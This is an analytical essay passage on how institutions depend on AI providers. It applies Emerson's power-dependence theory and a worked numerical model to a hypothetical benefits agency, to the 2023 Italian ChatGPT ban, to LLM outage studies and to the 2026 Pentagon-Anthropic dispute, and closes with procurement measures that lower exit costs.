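A provider that heard about the abandoned blank page would learn that the benefits agency prefers a poor form to a backlog. Whether the provider could use this to get a higher price or a longer contract depends on how badly the agency needs the system and whether it believes the provider would take the system away.

### Dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson defined the power of one party, B, over another, A, as the amount of resistance from A that B could overcome. He treated this power as equal to A's dependence on B. That dependence rises with how much A cares about goals that B can help or hinder, and falls if A can reach those goals some other way with less effort or sacrifice.

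One of Emerson's examples is a home builder who needs a loan. If another bank opens in town, the first bank loses some of its power over her, although it has as much money as before. Emerson therefore thought it was empty to say that someone "has power" without saying over whom.

On this account, power can go unseen for years, because it shows only when one party demands something the other would rather refuse. A provider that has never asked the benefits agency for anything may therefore still have a good deal of power over it. The demand can also have little to do with the original need. Emerson writes that a person who depends on someone for love and respect may let that person draw them into crime. Similarly, a provider whose software reads claim forms could ask the agency to support it in a quarrel with a regulator.

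The provider usually depends on the agency too, because it wants the agency's money. A provider with three customers has to be more careful not to lose the agency than one with 3,000, which can afford to lose a customer.

Emerson's actors are people or groups, who could make a demand even if they never do, whereas the form reader could not make one. The agency depends on the form reader in the everyday sense, but the power that comes with this dependence belongs to whoever can grant or withhold the system.

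Emerson also distinguished becoming less dependent from getting used to dependence. He called the latter "cost reduction". People change their values so that meeting a demand hurts less, but they remain just as exposed to the next one. An agency that comes to like tick boxes has done this. It could instead reduce its dependence by keeping its caseworkers in practice at reading letters.

### A numerical model

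The figures in this model are invented. Suppose the agency is considering a rule that every form must have a blank page. The rule would bring benefits worth b = 3 million, but there is a probability p = 0.4 that it would overwhelm the system and stop it working. A stoppage would cost L = 10 million in overtime, late payments and repairs, so the expected loss is pL = 0.4 × 10 million = 4 million. This exceeds the benefits, so the agency drops the rule.

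If a second supplier could take over much of the work within days, a stoppage might cost only 5 million. The expected loss would fall to 2 million, and the agency would adopt the rule, even though neither the rule nor the original software had changed.

Now suppose the provider can credibly threaten to withdraw the system unless the agency meets its demands. The agency must either make a concession or lose 10 million for certain, so it should be willing to concede anything worth less than 10 million. The provider could ask for a higher price, a five-year contract or a favourable statement to a parliamentary committee.

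Nobody could strike such a bargain with the form reader, because its error rate would be the same if the agency paid 5 million more for it or praised it in parliament. If a system's behaviour does not depend on concessions, the agency gives it only what helps to keep it running, and only while that costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

| Situation | p | L (millions) | pL (millions) | Does the agency drop a rule worth 3 million? | Upper limit on what a party able to withdraw the system could extract (millions) |
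| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original case | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | Yes | 10 |
| Second supplier | 0.4 | 5 | 2 | No | 5 |
| Software that copes better with free text | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | No | 10 |
| Agency has dismissed the staff who read letters | 0.4 | 14 | 5.6 | Yes | 14 |

With better software, the agency can add its blank page, but it is just as vulnerable if its provider withdraws. A second supplier helps with both problems.

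Accommodation can lead to leverage because an agency that keeps its tick boxes has less use for staff who can read letters. If it dismisses them, L, the loss from a stoppage, rises from 10 million to 14 million. The agency then drops the rule if the chance of a stoppage is above about 21%, rather than 30%. It will give up more without being asked, and anyone who can withdraw the system can demand more.

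The amounts in the last column are ceilings. The provider would lose a customer by withdrawing the system, so the agency may think the provider is bluffing. If the agency believes there is only a 30% chance that the provider would withdraw it, the agency should concede no more than 3 million. A provider that has already cut off another customer will be easier to believe. But a provider that uses its leverage too often gives its customers a reason to look elsewhere, and Emerson expected people who depend on a single lender to welcome a new one.

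### Telling threats from plans

To threaten someone is to commit to making them worse off in a way you otherwise would not. Whether a party is making a threat therefore depends on what it would have done if the other side had been unable to give it anything.

Anthropic's model retirements look like plans, because they follow published dates and apply to customers in general. A retirement would look different if the provider brought the date forward for one customer that had refused a price rise, and saved nothing by doing so. Companies that would leave a high-tax country anyway are also carrying out a plan, however much their departure alarms the government. The subscribers whose complaints brought back GPT-4o are harder to classify, because some who cancelled may have wanted to punish OpenAI and others may have stopped liking the product.

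A company's internal papers may show what it intended before it made its demand. It also helps to know whether the company treated other customers the same way, and whether carrying out its warning would cost it money. Showing that the danger disappears once the agency gives way isn't enough, because the danger also disappears when an agency heeds an honest warning, such as one that the software will misread free text.

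### Italy's ban and other interruptions

We can get some idea of L when an AI system suddenly becomes unavailable. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the regulator. The regulator had leverage over OpenAI because it made the end of the ban depend on those changes.

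*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) tracked more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. More people in Italy also began using tools that get around internet blocks, so some of the recovery may have come from people who had regained access to ChatGPT.

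Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), reports more mixed results from data on more than 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. It would be unwise to quote the 50% fall without this result.

Investors seem to have taken the ban more seriously. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less during the ban than shares of less exposed companies. Four weeks without a chatbot could hardly have reduced a company's lifetime profits by that much. Investors may have expected a longer ban or stricter regulation, in which case the figure reflects those expectations as well as the cost of the interruption.

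These results are now mainly of historical interest. ChatGPT was four months old when the ban began, and few institutions had dismissed staff or redesigned their work because of it.

Outages are more frequent, and nobody can end one by making a concession. In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models*, Xiaoyu Chu and colleagues (2025) studied the failure records of eight services from three providers. ChatGPT failed less often than Claude but took longer to recover, so a customer can't choose a provider by counting failures alone. A hospital that can manage without its AI scribe for an hour but not for a day might prefer frequent short failures to rare long ones.

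In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2025), Qiang Cheng and colleagues found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages. This suggests that some investors had come to rely on ChatGPT, but postponing a trade for a few hours may do an investor very little harm.

Outages show what people lose before they have time to adjust. They are a poor guide to the effects of giving up a system permanently, because an institution would then have to retrain staff and move its data but could also find a substitute. The shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 would be more informative if researchers measured how customers coped.

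### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, stopped using Claude, Anthropic's AI, after a public dispute. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute began. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

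In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

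On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency if it refused. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth's formal designations followed in early March. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an order of 6 March required the department to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which meant by 2 September.

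The department's wish to change suppliers looks like a plan, since it wanted a product without restrictions and Anthropic would not sell it one. The designation looks more like a threat. The District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the restrictions were in force, and had identified no supply chain risk before 2 March. The department also continued to pursue a contract immediately after taking action against Anthropic. It is hard to see why a signed contract would have reassured officials who really feared sabotage.

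The department answered that Anthropic's conduct in the dispute had given it a new reason to worry. An official memorandum, quoted by Bot Mutiny, cited the refusal and an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. If the worry was genuine, the department might have excluded the company even with nothing to gain from the negotiations, and the designation would fail the test for a threat. But the department announced the designation in advance, with a deadline and a way to avoid it, which counts against that reading.

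Anthropic's refusal is easier to see as a plan, since it offered to help the department leave. But Anthropic did supply Claude only on two conditions, which the department had accepted for some time. In that sense, Anthropic had leverage until the department decided it would rather lose Claude than keep accepting them.

The courts have disagreed about the designations, partly because Hegseth used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, though she accepted that the department could choose its own suppliers. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model might shut down during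 a military operation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, one designation had been struck down and the other was still in force.

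### What it cost to leave

The department did manage to leave Anthropic, in about seven months. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that about 90% of the transition was complete by 10 September, eight days after the deadline, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of it. By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report reprinted by Prensa Libre.

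Michael said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He had negotiated with Anthropic himself and written the memorandum against it, which makes his praise for the replacements somewhat less credible. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes of work with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the inability to build agents or use AI in an email inbox, so the comparison isn't very informative about the models.

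In the model's terms, the department either valued unrestricted use more than it feared losing Claude or expected Anthropic to give in. We can't tell which from the outcome, so the case doesn't provide a figure for b. A schedule also doesn't give the cost in money, and a benefits agency with a small technology team could find the same task much harder.

The phase-out suggests that an immediate stop would have been disruptive. The government required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while calling it a danger to national security. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that Anthropic pointed out this contradiction in court. Hegseth had said in February that there were many other vendors, but Michael later admitted that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" and called this a mistake. Both statements can be true if suitable substitutes existed but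 were not yet installed in classified systems. L therefore depends on the amount of notice, because a loss that would be severe overnight may be manageable with six months to prepare.

Emerson's account also applies to Anthropic's dependence on the government. The threat of losing business gives no leverage over a company that would rather bear the loss than comply. Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, yet it did not accept the department's terms. It had said that removing the restrictions would "contradict our deeply held values".

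The designation may have had more effect on other providers. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals ruling, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If a provider leaves a restriction out of its next bid to avoid that label, the department will have gained a concession without asking for it. That would be an anticipated reaction in Friedrich's sense, but the feared reaction would be the customer's.

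Both sides made their demands openly, so the dispute is much better evidence of exit cost than of silent influence. If an officer had earlier dropped an idea because Anthropic's terms forbade it, accounts of the dispute would not include it.

Part of the dispute does involve anticipation. In its memorandum, the department questioned whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. The District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company had no back-door access to the deployed model and no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. According to Bot Mutiny, the appeals majority replied that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. Either way, officials expected that the provider might withdraw and responded by dropping it.

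### Reducing the exit cost

Institutions can limit a provider's leverage by making a withdrawal less damaging or less likely. In the model, the agency gains nothing if it drops the rule. With a second supplier, it gains a rule worth 3 million at an expected loss of 2 million, so the second supplier is worth at most 1 million for this decision alone. If keeping a second supplier on contract costs more than that, the agency would have to justify the expense by the supplier's value to its other plans, or by the smaller concessions the first provider could then demand.

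A second supplier also has to be able to do the work. The Pentagon's move to several models should make it easier to drop any one of them, provided staff use them often enough to find out what goes wrong. The suppliers may also depend on the same outside company. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude.

Staff who can do the work by hand are useful even when every supplier fails, but they are expensive because they work more slowly than software. A benefits agency might compromise by having each caseworker spend one week in eight reading letters, and by switching the system off for a day every quarter. This practice would maintain skills, and the shutdowns would let the agency measure part of L. Without that measurement, managers can only guess, and they may accommodate the system because they overestimate how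 badly they would cope without it.

Governments have begun to write some of these precautions into procurement rules. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, that told agencies to guard against depending on one vendor. Its suggestions included contract terms on transferring knowledge, moving data and models, and making prices transparent. The memorandum excluded national security systems, so it would not have covered the Pentagon's classified work.

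The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives customers of cloud services the right to switch providers. The notice period can be no more than two months, and the old provider normally has 30 days to complete the transfer. Switching charges are due to end in January 2027. These rules should make it easier for institutions that buy AI as a cloud service to leave a provider, mainly by helping them move their data and reducing fees. They won't help staff apply what they have learned about working around one system's mistakes to another system, or restore skills that staff have lost.

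The "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth ordered for the department's AI contracts in January 2026 removes a provider's contractual grounds for restricting what the customer does, but it does not make the system any easier to replace. It also forbids restrictions that might be sensible. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a warning that Claude was not reliable enough for that use, and a contract cannot change that.

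Running its own copy would protect an institution if the provider suddenly withdrew the system. The appeals majority remarked that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber", which suggests that this protection is limited. An old copy keeps working, but the institution still depends on somebody for improvements, and the copy will fall further behind competing systems every year.

An institution can usually get an exit clause most easily before it signs its first contract, when it can still choose another supplier. Once the benefits agency has dismissed most of its letter readers and fitted its forms to one product, the provider has little reason to offer good terms for leaving. The agency can still ask for them at renewal, but it will have more bargaining power if it has kept a few readers and tried a rival system on last month's claims.
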